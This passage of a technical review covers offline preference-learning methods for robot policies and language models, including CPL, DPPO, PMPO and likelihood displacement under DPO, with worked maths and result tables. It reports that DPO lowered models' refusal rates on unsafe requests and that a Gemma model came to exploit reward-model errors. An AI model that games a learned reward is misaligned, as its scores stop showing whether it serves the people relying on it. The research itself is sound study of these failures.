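This is the same logistic loss that reward-first methods use, with log-probabilities in place of predicted rewards. If the two segments are single steps from the same state, the loss reduces to Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train language models on preferences.

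Using a policy also ensures that $e^{A/\alpha}$ sums or integrates to 1 over the actions in each state, as it must for $A$ to be a valid optimal advantage. This condition is hard to enforce on an ordinary network when actions are continuous, but a policy satisfies it automatically because its probabilities sum or integrate to 1. The condition also rules out adding a constant to all the log-probabilities in a state, although one can do this with rewards.

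However, CPL does not solve the credit-assignment problem. With a discount of 1, the loss pushes up the log-probability of every action in the preferred segment equally, including any bad ones. CPL also has no step that estimates an action's long-term consequences. It relies on labels that reflect those consequences, so the labeller must recognise actions whose benefits come after the segment ends.

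### What the convergence theorem assumes

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given an unlimited number of preferences that follow the regret-based model. The result also requires a policy network flexible enough to represent that policy and a training loss that uses the labeller's discount factor. They acknowledge that this discount would be hard to communicate in practice.

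With unlimited data, the loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probability of every preference equals the true one. The difference in score between any two segments must therefore be the same under the learned advantages as under the true ones. The proof then eliminates one step at a time, shown here with a discount of 1 for simplicity. Since $e^{A/\alpha}$ sums to 1 over the actions in any state, for both the learned and true advantages, summing over every possible last action eliminates the last step from the equation. Repeating this eliminates all of one segment and all but one step of the other, which leaves the learned advantage equal to the true one for every state and action.

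The argument therefore requires preferences about segments that end in every possible action, including actions that appear in no recording. The preferences must also be noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts, because how much better one segment is than another is inferred from how often it wins. If a labeller always picks the better segment, only the order of the segments can be inferred.

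A further proposition guarantees that CPL learns the optimal policy for *some* reward function, however few preferences it is trained on. This guarantee is weak, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. If the reward for each action is $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, then $\pi$ is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, even if it chooses actions at random.

### Why finite data leave many policies

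Suppose the temperature and discount are both 1, and the policy's summed log-probabilities are −4 for the preferred segment and −5 for the rejected one. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the label is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Sums of −7 and −8 give the same loss, although both segments have become less likely. If the segments are two steps long, the geometric mean of the action probabilities in the preferred segment has fallen from 0.135 to 0.030. The lost probability has gone to other actions in those states, and the loss on this comparison is the same whether or not those actions appear in the dataset.

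The general problem is easiest to see by treating training as logistic regression. Hejna and colleagues turn each comparison into a vector with one entry for every state-action pair. The entry is $\gamma^t$ if the pair occurs at step $t$ of the preferred segment, $-\gamma^t$ if it occurs at step $t$ of the rejected segment, and 0 if it occurs in neither. The loss depends on the policy only through the dot products of these vectors with the vector of its log-probabilities, so any change to the policy that preserves those products does not change the loss.

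A small set of comparisons can leave many policies that fit it equally well. A grid with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 log-probabilities, of which 3,000 are free because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. A hundred comparisons fix at most a hundred combinations of these log-probabilities, and a robot arm with continuous states and actions has infinitely many log-probabilities. Using a neural network narrows the choice of policy because similar states share parameters, but the network can still give high probability to actions that don't appear in the recordings. To keep the policy closer to the data, Hejna and colleagues give rejected segments less weight and start training from a policy cloned from the recordings.

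### Dense and sparse comparisons on Meta-World

The main test of CPL, published in 2023, used the Meta-World recordings and scripted regret-based labels described earlier. Hejna and colleagues built two kinds of preference set from the 64-step segments. The dense set has 2,500 segments with every possible pair labelled, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The sparse set has 20,000 segments, each used only once, so it has 10,000 comparisons but covers much more behaviour.

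The reward-first rival fitted a reward network to the same labels and then ran implicit Q-learning. Its reward network assumed return-based preferences, but with regret-based labels it ends up approximating the optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues prove that an exact advantage, used as a reward, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the choice of labels does not obviously handicap this rival. The cloning baseline copied all the segments first and then only the preferred ones. These are the success rates, in per cent, for policies that receive the positions of the objects rather than images:

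| Task | Cloning, dense | Reward-first, dense | CPL, dense | Cloning, sparse | Reward-first, sparse | CPL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 66.9 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Button Press | 21.6 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Door Open | 63.3 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Drawer Open | 62.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Plate Slide | 41.6 | 49.6 | 61.1 | 41.9 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
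| Sweep Into | 51.9 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

CPL beat the reward-first method on every task with dense comparisons and on five of six with sparse ones, although the sparse results for Door Open and Plate Slide are too close to separate. Its average lead was about 10 points with the dense set and 5 with the sparse set. The lead was wider with the dense set, which has fewer segments, because the reward-first method scored 7 points lower there than with the sparse set, while CPL scored only about 1 point lower. Switching between the sets changes both the number of segments and the number of labels, so these results can't show which of the two matters.

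A separate experiment kept 5,000 segments fixed and increased the number of comparisons per segment, from 2 to 16 in the published plot for Drawer Open. CPL improved with more comparisons on every task except Plate Slide. The reward-first method changed less and sometimes got worse, perhaps because its reward network underfitted the larger label sets. This is better evidence that CPL benefits from density. A plausible reason is that a mediocre segment in only one comparison either wins or loses, while one in 16 comparisons will win some and lose others, so the updates that raise and lower the probability of its actions partly cancel. But Hejna and colleagues tuned both methods at 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings throughout, which may have hurt the method with more settings to tune. The Drawer Open plot also averages only two training runs.

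CPL's advantage shrank when the policies worked from 64-by-64-pixel images. With dense labels, CPL averaged 64.5 and the reward-first method averaged 61.5. With sparse labels, the averages were 65.4 and 64.9. Hejna and colleagues randomly shifted the images during training, and they suspect that this helped the reward-first method learn better values. CPL was still smaller, with 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million, and it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

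CPL also beat policies cloned from only the best 5% or 10% of episodes, as ranked by the true reward. This shows that CPL beats copying the best behaviour in the data. Hejna and colleagues also take it as a sign that CPL improves on that behaviour, but the result doesn't establish this. The best 5% is just 125 of the 2,500 episodes for each task, and a policy cloned from so few can fail often even if every one of them succeeded. On Button Press, no offline method had a success rate above 32%, well below the roughly 50% that the source policies were trained to reach.

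Each figure in the table is also a method's highest average over a window of eight checkpoints during training. Finding that window requires testing checkpoints in the simulator, which someone with only the recordings could not do. Every method benefits from this choice, so the ranking may still hold, but the absolute success rates are optimistic.

### Keeping values without a reward network

Inverse Preference Learning removes the reward network but keeps the value function. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the fact that the $Q$-function of a fixed policy already determines the reward. If an action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, then the reward is the difference:

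$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, an action worth 5 that leads to a state worth 4.5 must have a reward of $5-4.05=0.95$. The method computes these implied rewards for the steps of each segment, adds them up as the return-based model requires, and adjusts $Q$ so that the totals fit the labels. It alternates between adjusting $Q$ this way and updating $V$ with an existing offline algorithm, such as implicit Q-learning. Information can therefore pass from one recording to another, as in a reward-first method.

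The labels don't determine the level of the rewards, so training may never converge. With a discount of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every $Q$-value in a task that never ends. As the policy improves, the values can keep drifting upwards. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing the squared implied rewards, which keeps them near zero. They prove that if the underlying offline algorithm converges, the method with this penalty converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best balances fitting the labels against the penalty. They report that the method performs competitively with transformer-based reward models and varies less between runs.

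*Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (2026) also fits the value function to preferences. It replaces the usual consistency loss with one that aligns the values with the labels, which substantially improved learning in an ablation. Both approaches are less simple than CPL, but they can work out long-term consequences from the recordings.

### Matching preferred behaviour

Instead of deriving its loss from a value or an advantage, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) measures how closely the policy matches each segment. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, define the distance between a policy and a segment of $k$ steps as

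$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\lVert\tilde a-a_t\rVert_2\big]$$

DPPO measures the distance between a policy and a segment as the average difference between the actions the policy would take and the recorded ones. Training uses a logistic loss, as in CPL, to bring the policy closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. Without modification, this loss has the same weakness as CPL's, since it doesn't change when the policy moves away from both segments by the same amount. DPPO addresses this by giving the rejected segment a lower weight, and CPL adopted the same remedy.

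DPPO also uses the unlabelled recordings. It first trains a classifier to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then uses it to label random pairs from the behaviour data. Because the classifier compares whole segments, it needs no assumption about how single steps add up to a preference. But it could still predict a strong preference between two almost identical segments from the same run, so An and colleagues push its prediction towards 0.5 when two segments largely overlap. In tests on Hopper medium-replay, performance depended on both this smoothing and the lower weight on rejected segments.

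The DPPO experiments used 100 to 500 human labels per task and compared DPPO with Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer followed by implicit Q-learning. The locomotion rows below are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. In the pen task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must manipulate a pen, and in the kitchen task, an arm must complete several chores in order.

| Data | Implicit Q-learning with true rewards | Preference Transformer | DPPO |
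|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 73.2 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 92.3 | 87.1 | 102.8 |
| Pen | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

DPPO beat the true-reward method by about 10 points on the medium-expert sets but trailed it by 18 points on medium-replay. One would expect this of a method that mostly selects which recorded behaviour to match, since half of each medium-expert set is expert behaviour. An and colleagues attribute DPPO's large lead on the pen task to the difficulty of learning values for 24-dimensional actions. Another possible reason is that the pen data include human demonstrations, and a policy does well by staying close to them.

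DPPO's lead over the Preference Transformer is less certain. On Hopper medium-replay, An and colleagues report 73.2 for DPPO and 59.7 for the transformer. Kim and colleagues, who developed the transformer, had reported 84.54 for it on the same dataset, and An and colleagues used the labels Kim and colleagues released. The transformer's scores in the new test had a standard deviation of 25.8 across runs, so chance or implementation could account for much of the difference.

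Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization, the method of Kang and colleagues, separates what the policy *can* do from what it *should* do. An encoder compresses each trajectory into a vector $z$, called its context, and the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ learns to reproduce a trajectory when it receives the matching context. This part needs no labels. The labels serve to find the context $z^*$ of the most preferred behaviour, by minimising

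$$\max\big(\ell(z^*,z^+)-\ell(z^*,z^-)+m,\ 0\big)$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the contexts of the preferred and rejected trajectories, $\ell$ is a distance and $m$ is a margin. If $m=1$ and $z^*$ is 2 away from the preferred context and 2.5 from the rejected one, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the rejected context is at least 1 farther away. As Kang and colleagues explain, training combines this loss with the reproduction loss, so the preferences also shape the encoder. When the agent acts, the policy receives $z^*$ as its context.

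The context serves the same purpose as the target return in a Decision Transformer, but a vector can describe a style of movement that a single number cannot. Kang and colleagues argue that compressing a complex preference into one reward per step loses such information, and they report better results than offline algorithms that use learned or even true rewards. The method's weakness is that $z^*$ does not have to match any recorded trajectory. If it is far from all of them, the policy has not been trained on the behaviour that the context describes.

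### Correcting for who produced each segment

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object to CPL's assumption that the optimal policy produced the recordings. The optimal advantage scores an action as if the optimal policy took over afterwards. But recordings often come from several policies of very different skill, and the outcome of a good action depends on which policy acts next. In their example, recordings from the optimal policy make one state look better, while recordings from a weaker policy make another look better. A method that assumes the optimal policy produced both sets has to treat the conflict as randomness in the environment, and may learn to head for the wrong state. Cho and colleagues call this problem likelihood mismatch.

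Their correction labels each segment with the policy $\pi_b$ that generated it and replaces $Q^*$ with that policy's own value function:

$$f(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]=\alpha\sum_t\big[\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)-\bar D_t\big]$$

The first term on the right is CPL's score without the discount. The second, $\bar D_t$, is the expected discounted divergence between $\pi_b$ and the optimal policy over the steps that would follow if $\pi_b$ continued. Suppose two one-step segments both have a log-probability of −0.5, but an expert produced one and a novice with $\bar D=0.8$ produced the other. CPL gives each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With $\alpha=1$, the corrected scores are −0.5 for the expert's segment and −1.3 for the novice's, which raises the expert's probability to 0.69.

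The loss uses the policy being trained in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. It therefore moves that policy towards the behaviour that generated preferred segments and away from the behaviour that generated rejected ones, both at the recorded actions and over many future steps. Cho and colleagues tested this on Meta-World data from single policies and from mixtures, and report significant improvements.

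The correction requires knowing which controller generated each segment, which is easy when researchers make the dataset themselves but often impossible with existing recordings. It also assumes that a preference reflects how the same controller would have continued after the segment. A viewer comparing two identical grasps has no reason to prefer the expert's unless the segments show what happens next or the viewer knows who was in control.

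### Learning from synthetic failures

CPL's loss leaves actions outside the data unconstrained, and one response is to add examples of such actions and mark them as bad. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks where the only reward is for success. The method treats successful behaviour as preferred, without anyone comparing clips, and contrasts it with recorded failures and with synthetic behaviour outside the data. It has no value function, so it avoids the overoptimistic values that arise when rewards are rare and data coverage is poor.

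An unofficial and possibly inaccurate summary of *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* on the website Paper Notes describes a method that samples steps from a successful run, in order, and makes two degraded copies. The first copy adds random Gaussian noise to each action. The second replaces each action with the one recorded in the most similar state from the failed runs. The method then trains the policy with CPL's loss, using the original steps as the preferred segment and the degraded copies as the rejected ones.

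If a successful run contains a push of 0.50, the noisy copy might contain a push of 0.62 in the same state. If no recording contained 0.62, CPL could move probability to it without raising the loss, but with the noisy copy in the data, doing so raises the loss. The label is wrong, however, if the noisy action works as well as the original or better. The paper proves that the policy approaches the successful behaviour as the loss goes to zero, but the proof requires the degraded segments to cover all possible actions in the states that successful runs visit. The experiments used small noise, which covers only actions close to the successful ones.

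The first four rows below show normalised scores for tasks with a simulated hand. The last three show success rates on locomotion tasks whose original rewards were converted to success or failure using a cut-off at the 75th percentile. ReBRAC is an offline algorithm that learns values while keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Dataset | ReBRAC | CPL | Method with synthetic failures |
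|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 103.5 | 100.1 | 119.1 |
| Door, cloned | 1.1 | 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Hammer, cloned | 6.7 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| Relocate, expert | 106.6 | 110.2 | 111.2 |
| Walker2D, medium | 42.0 | 85.3 | 98.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 21.0 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 0.0 | 47.3 | 100.0 |

The results fit this explanation, since the new method barely improves on CPL for Relocate, where the data come from an expert, and improves much more on the cloned sets, where coverage is poor. Its scores on the cloned sets are still low, at 16.3 and 28.4. The largest gains in locomotion are partly due to weak baselines, since another offline algorithm, CDE, scored 97.0 on Hopper medium-expert and 95.2 on HalfCheetah medium-expert. CDE reweights the recorded rewards by how often states and actions occur, so a method that learns from rewards can also do well on these tasks.

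The method also learned from images on 16 Meta-World tasks, using expert demonstrations and no rewards. It beat behaviour cloning on nearly all of them, with success rates of 67.7% against 25.0% on the soccer task and 73.3% against 49.0% on peg insertion. These demonstrations contain no failed attempts to take actions from, so the gain probably comes from the noisy copies.

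## Adding positive feedback to the comparison loss

Synthetic failures give CPL more behaviour to avoid, but a more common remedy is positive feedback, which raises the probability of preferred or recorded actions regardless of what happens to the rejected ones. Direct methods need it because their loss depends on the gap between two segments, and training can widen that gap while making both segments less likely. However, a policy that copies preferred segments also copies their mistakes, and most preferred segments are not good when good behaviour is rare in the recordings.

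### When preferred actions become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this problem likelihood displacement and studied it in language models. Most of their experiments use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares a preferred response $y^+$ with a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt $x$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big],\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

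where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. As with CPL, lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

By their definition, likelihood displacement has occurred if training reduced the loss and yet the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)$$

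The lost probability shifts to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are as good as $y^+$, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed the effect on long responses, conflicts between training examples or models that were too small. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows how far the probability of the preferred answer fell during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

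| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Fall in probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
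| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, much of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each word by taking the dot product of the word's vector with an internal state $h$, then turns the scores into probabilities. Let the vectors be (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". If $h=(1,-1)$, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (0, −1). The component they share cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction raises the score of "Yes". When $h$ reaches (1, −5), the probability of "Never"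 is close to 0, but "No" has fallen to 0.27 and "Yes" has risen to 0.73. The comparison loss, with a scale of 1 and no reference model, has still fallen from 0.313 to 0.007.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. If $H^+$ is the sum of those states over the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Training on higher-scoring pairs reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs increased it. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict this effect.

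DPO made two models refuse unsafe requests less often, even though it was meant to train them to refuse. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and refusals were preferred. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, measured by a length-corrected version of the score, raised the refusal rate further than the supervised term did.

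These are small models from 2024, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves a model's ability to follow instructions, so displacement is probably often benign. They did not test robot policies. But CPL's loss also depends only on a difference in log-probabilities, and two segments recorded from the same controller can be as similar as two refusals, so there is good reason to expect the same problem with CPL.

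### Starting from a cloned policy

The simplest remedy is to train by behaviour cloning first and then switch to the comparison loss. Hejna and colleagues cloned all the segments in the preference set, both preferred and rejected, before training with CPL's loss. On the dense Meta-World data, this pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They suggest it helps where actions outside the data are especially harmful. It may hurt elsewhere because the recordings came from policies that failed about half the time, so the cloned policy starts out imitating those failures.

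Cloning affects only where training starts, and nothing in the comparison loss keeps the policy near that point afterwards. In the single-prompt experiment, Razin and colleagues first trained their models to give the preferred answers, but DPO still made those answers less likely. Skipping this supervised stage did not avoid the problem, as they found similar displacement in models trained without it.

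### Adding a likelihood term

A likelihood term keeps the positive feedback active throughout training. It adds behaviour cloning on the preferred segments to the comparison loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}}-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma^+}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)\Big]$$

The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of the positive feedback. In the earlier example, summed log-probabilities of −4 for the preferred segment and −5 for the rejected one gave the same comparison loss, 0.313, as sums of −7 and −8. With $\eta=0.1$, the total losses become 0.713 and 1.013, so training now favours the policy that gives the preferred segment a higher probability.

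The balance between the two parts of this loss shifts during training. As in reward fitting, the push from the comparison shrinks as the prediction improves. With a temperature of 1, it falls to 0.05 at 95% confidence, while the push from the likelihood term stays at $\eta$, here 0.1. Late in training, the policy may therefore learn more from copying the preferred segments than from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

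Hejna and colleagues tried a version of CPL that clones all the behaviour data instead of only the preferred segments. They derive it by minimising CPL's loss while limiting how far the policy may diverge from the recorded behaviour. They show why this kind of limit is needed with an example that has one state and three actions. If the labels compare only the first two actions and each wins half the time, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits the labels perfectly. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that the labels don't cover. The average cloning loss on the two recorded actions is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second, so adding a cloning term gives the first policy the lower total loss.

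A likelihood term is also justified as protection against over-optimisation, where a policy scores well on a learned reward by exploiting its errors. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, a 2024 analysis by Liu, Lu and colleagues, calls the supervised loss "implicitly an adversarial regularizer" in its subtitle. Razin and colleagues and later work on displacement both cite this analysis.

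The algebra behind this idea is short. Suppose that many reward functions fit the labels about equally well, and that training picks the most pessimistic of them, meaning the one that gives the learned policy the smallest lead over some baseline, such as the preferred responses. For any reward $r$, the best policy that pays a penalty for leaving the reference model satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

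Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and it equals the value of that policy after the penalty. Subtracting the baseline's average reward from $c(x)$ gives the policy's lead:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{baseline}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model is fixed, so the supervised term keeps this lead small by making the baseline's responses likely. However, this protection is only as good as the baseline. Razin and colleagues also list this analysis among those whose guarantees depend on sufficient coverage.

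### Giving rejected segments less weight

CPL's main remedy needs no extra term. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(S^+-\lambda S^-)}\big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the sums of −4 and −5 give $S^+-\lambda S^-=-1.5$ and a loss of 1.70. The sums of −7 and −8 give −3 and a loss of 3.05, which breaks the tie in favour of the policy that keeps both segments likely. Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that if two comparisons have the same loss at $\lambda=1$, the one whose segments are less likely under the policy has the higher loss for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

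At $\lambda=0$, the rejected segment disappears from the loss, which becomes $\log(1+e^{-S^+})$. The loss is 4.02 when $S^+=-4$ and 7.00 when $S^+=-7$, almost exactly the negative log-probability. When the preferred segment is unlikely, the loss is therefore nearly the same as behaviour cloning on preferred segments. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 thus moves the loss from pure comparison to something close to pure copying.

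When $\lambda$ is below 1, the loss no longer fits the Bradley-Terry model. At $\lambda=0.5$, the sums of −4 for the preferred segment and −5 for the other give the observed label a predicted probability of only 0.18, even though the policy scores the preferred segment higher. The proof that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited data covers only $\lambda=1$.

This regulariser performed best of those that Hejna and colleagues tried. In an ablation on Drawer Open, CPL generally did well at every value of $\lambda$ they tested, but they found that more tuning would have improved its results. Tuning $\lambda$ by success rate requires running the policy, as does choosing checkpoints.

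Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, apply the same idea to language models by multiplying the rejected response's term in $m$ by a factor $f$, usually below 1. Their analysis of a single training step shows that lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one whenever the gradients of the two log-probabilities point in similar directions. This was true of 71.4% of the test pairs with Llama 3-8B. A smaller $f$ weakens that effect, but it also weakens the contrast between the two responses, so the model ranks fewer pairs correctly.

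They tested 16 settings, some with a fixed $f$ and others with an $f$ that changed during training. These are some of the scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions for which GPT-4o graded the answers:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO ($f=1$) | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| $f=0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| $f=0.8$ | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| $f=0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |
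| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |

Reducing the weight too far clearly hurt both models. The gains from a small reduction are much less certain, since only seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. The effect on displacement is clearer. At $f=0.95$, the model's perplexity on preferred responses, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. But that setting scored slightly below DPO on MT-Bench with Llama, so fixing displacement does not by itself improve the answers. Raising the weight instead, with $f=1.05$, soon made Llama produce unreadable text.

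### Separate weights for accepted and rejected samples

A single factor ties the positive and negative feedback together, and both still need pairs. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, separate them. Their method, PMPO, was developed at Google DeepMind and needs only a label of accepted or rejected for each sample. Writing $\omega$ for the weight on accepted samples and $\kappa$ for the weight on staying close to a reference policy, it maximises

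$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]-(1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The last term is the average of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the reference policy's actions. Since the reference is fixed, minimizing this term is equivalent to cloning those actions. With $\omega=1$ and $\kappa=0$, the objective reduces to cloning the accepted samples.

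Learning from rejected samples alone requires the closeness term. Suppose the reference policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is always rejected. The sensible result is to remove it and rescale the others to 0.71 and 0.29. Lowering the second action's log-probability alone doesn't achieve this, because it doesn't determine how to divide the probability between the other two, and the objective grows without limit as the second action's probability approaches zero. The closeness term determines that division by cloning everything the reference policy does, and the negative term cancels the part that was rejected.

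Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this online on simulated control tasks, including making a humanoid stand, walk and run. At each state, the current policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function marked the best two as accepted and the others as rejected. PMPO learned from accepted samples, rejected samples or both, and matched or beat an established algorithm that uses only positive feedback. The choice of $\kappa$ hardly mattered with accepted samples alone. With rejected samples alone, learning required a $\kappa$ above about 1. With both kinds, the best performance on every task generally required a $\kappa$ above 0.5.

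Their offline experiment used 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm stacking objects, with camera images as input. They trained a value function on all the episodes and used it to label the steps of the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. The cloning term used all 140,000.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 24 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Accepted steps and cloning | 26 |
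| Rejected steps and cloning | 77 |
| Accepted steps, rejected steps and cloning | 93 |

Positive feedback alone achieved almost nothing in this experiment. The large gain came from rejected steps, and including accepted steps as well added another 16 points. Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain that the labelled episodes contained few good examples and many bad ones, so imitating only the accepted steps left too little data, while imitating every step meant imitating the failures too. They also say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The labels came from a value function trained on true rewards, which makes them more detailed than a person's judgement of a whole segment. The result is still a reason not to treat positive feedback as a substitute for negative feedback.

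In a test with the language model Gemma 2B, using both kinds of feedback raised the learned reward fastest. It also led the language model to exploit errors in the reward model soonest, after which a separate judge rated its answers lower. A closeness term therefore does not always prevent over-optimisation.

### How good the preferred segments are

All these positive terms depend on the quality of what they copy. A simple calculation shows how that quality depends on the recordings and the labels. Assume that every segment is either good or bad, that a share $q$ is good, and that the pairs are random. If both segments are good, the winner is good. If one is good and the other bad, the winner is good unless the label is wrong, which happens with probability $e$. The probability that the preferred segment is good is therefore

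$$q^2+2q(1-q)(1-e)$$

The rejected segment is good with probability $q^2+2q(1-q)e$.

| Good share $q$ | Label error $e$ on mixed pairs | Preferred segment is good | Rejected segment is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 15.4% | 4.6% |

When good behaviour is rare, choosing the better of two random segments can at most about double its share. If 10% of segments are good, 81% of the preferred segments are still bad even with perfect labels, because most pairs contain no good segment. Correcting every label error raises the share of preferred segments that are good only from 15.4% to 19%, whereas going from 10% to 50% good segments with perfect labels raises it from 19% to 75%. Larger rankings would help more than pairs, since with 10% good segments, the best of 16 random segments would be good about 81% of the time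 if the ranking contained no errors.

A given $\lambda$ can suit one dataset and not another, as the same numbers show. Suppose each comparison pushes its winner up with strength 1 and its loser down with strength $\lambda$. With $q=0.5$ and correct labels, the net push on bad segments is $0.25-0.75\lambda$, which is downward for any $\lambda$ above 0.33. With $q=0.1$, it is $0.81-0.99\lambda$, which is downward only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.82. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would push bad segments down in the first dataset and up in the second. Good segments in the second would still get about five times as much upward push per appearance, so the policy would improve on plain cloning. In real training the strengths vary with how well the policy already fits each pair, so these thresholds are only rough.

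The two-grade assumption also leaves out differences of degree and segments that mix good and bad steps. The better of two poor segments may still be worth copying if it avoids the worst mistakes. A high share of good winners also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the dense Meta-World test, where the source policies succeeded about half the time, CPL did much better than the baseline that finished by cloning only preferred segments.

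### Adding demonstrations and safety labels

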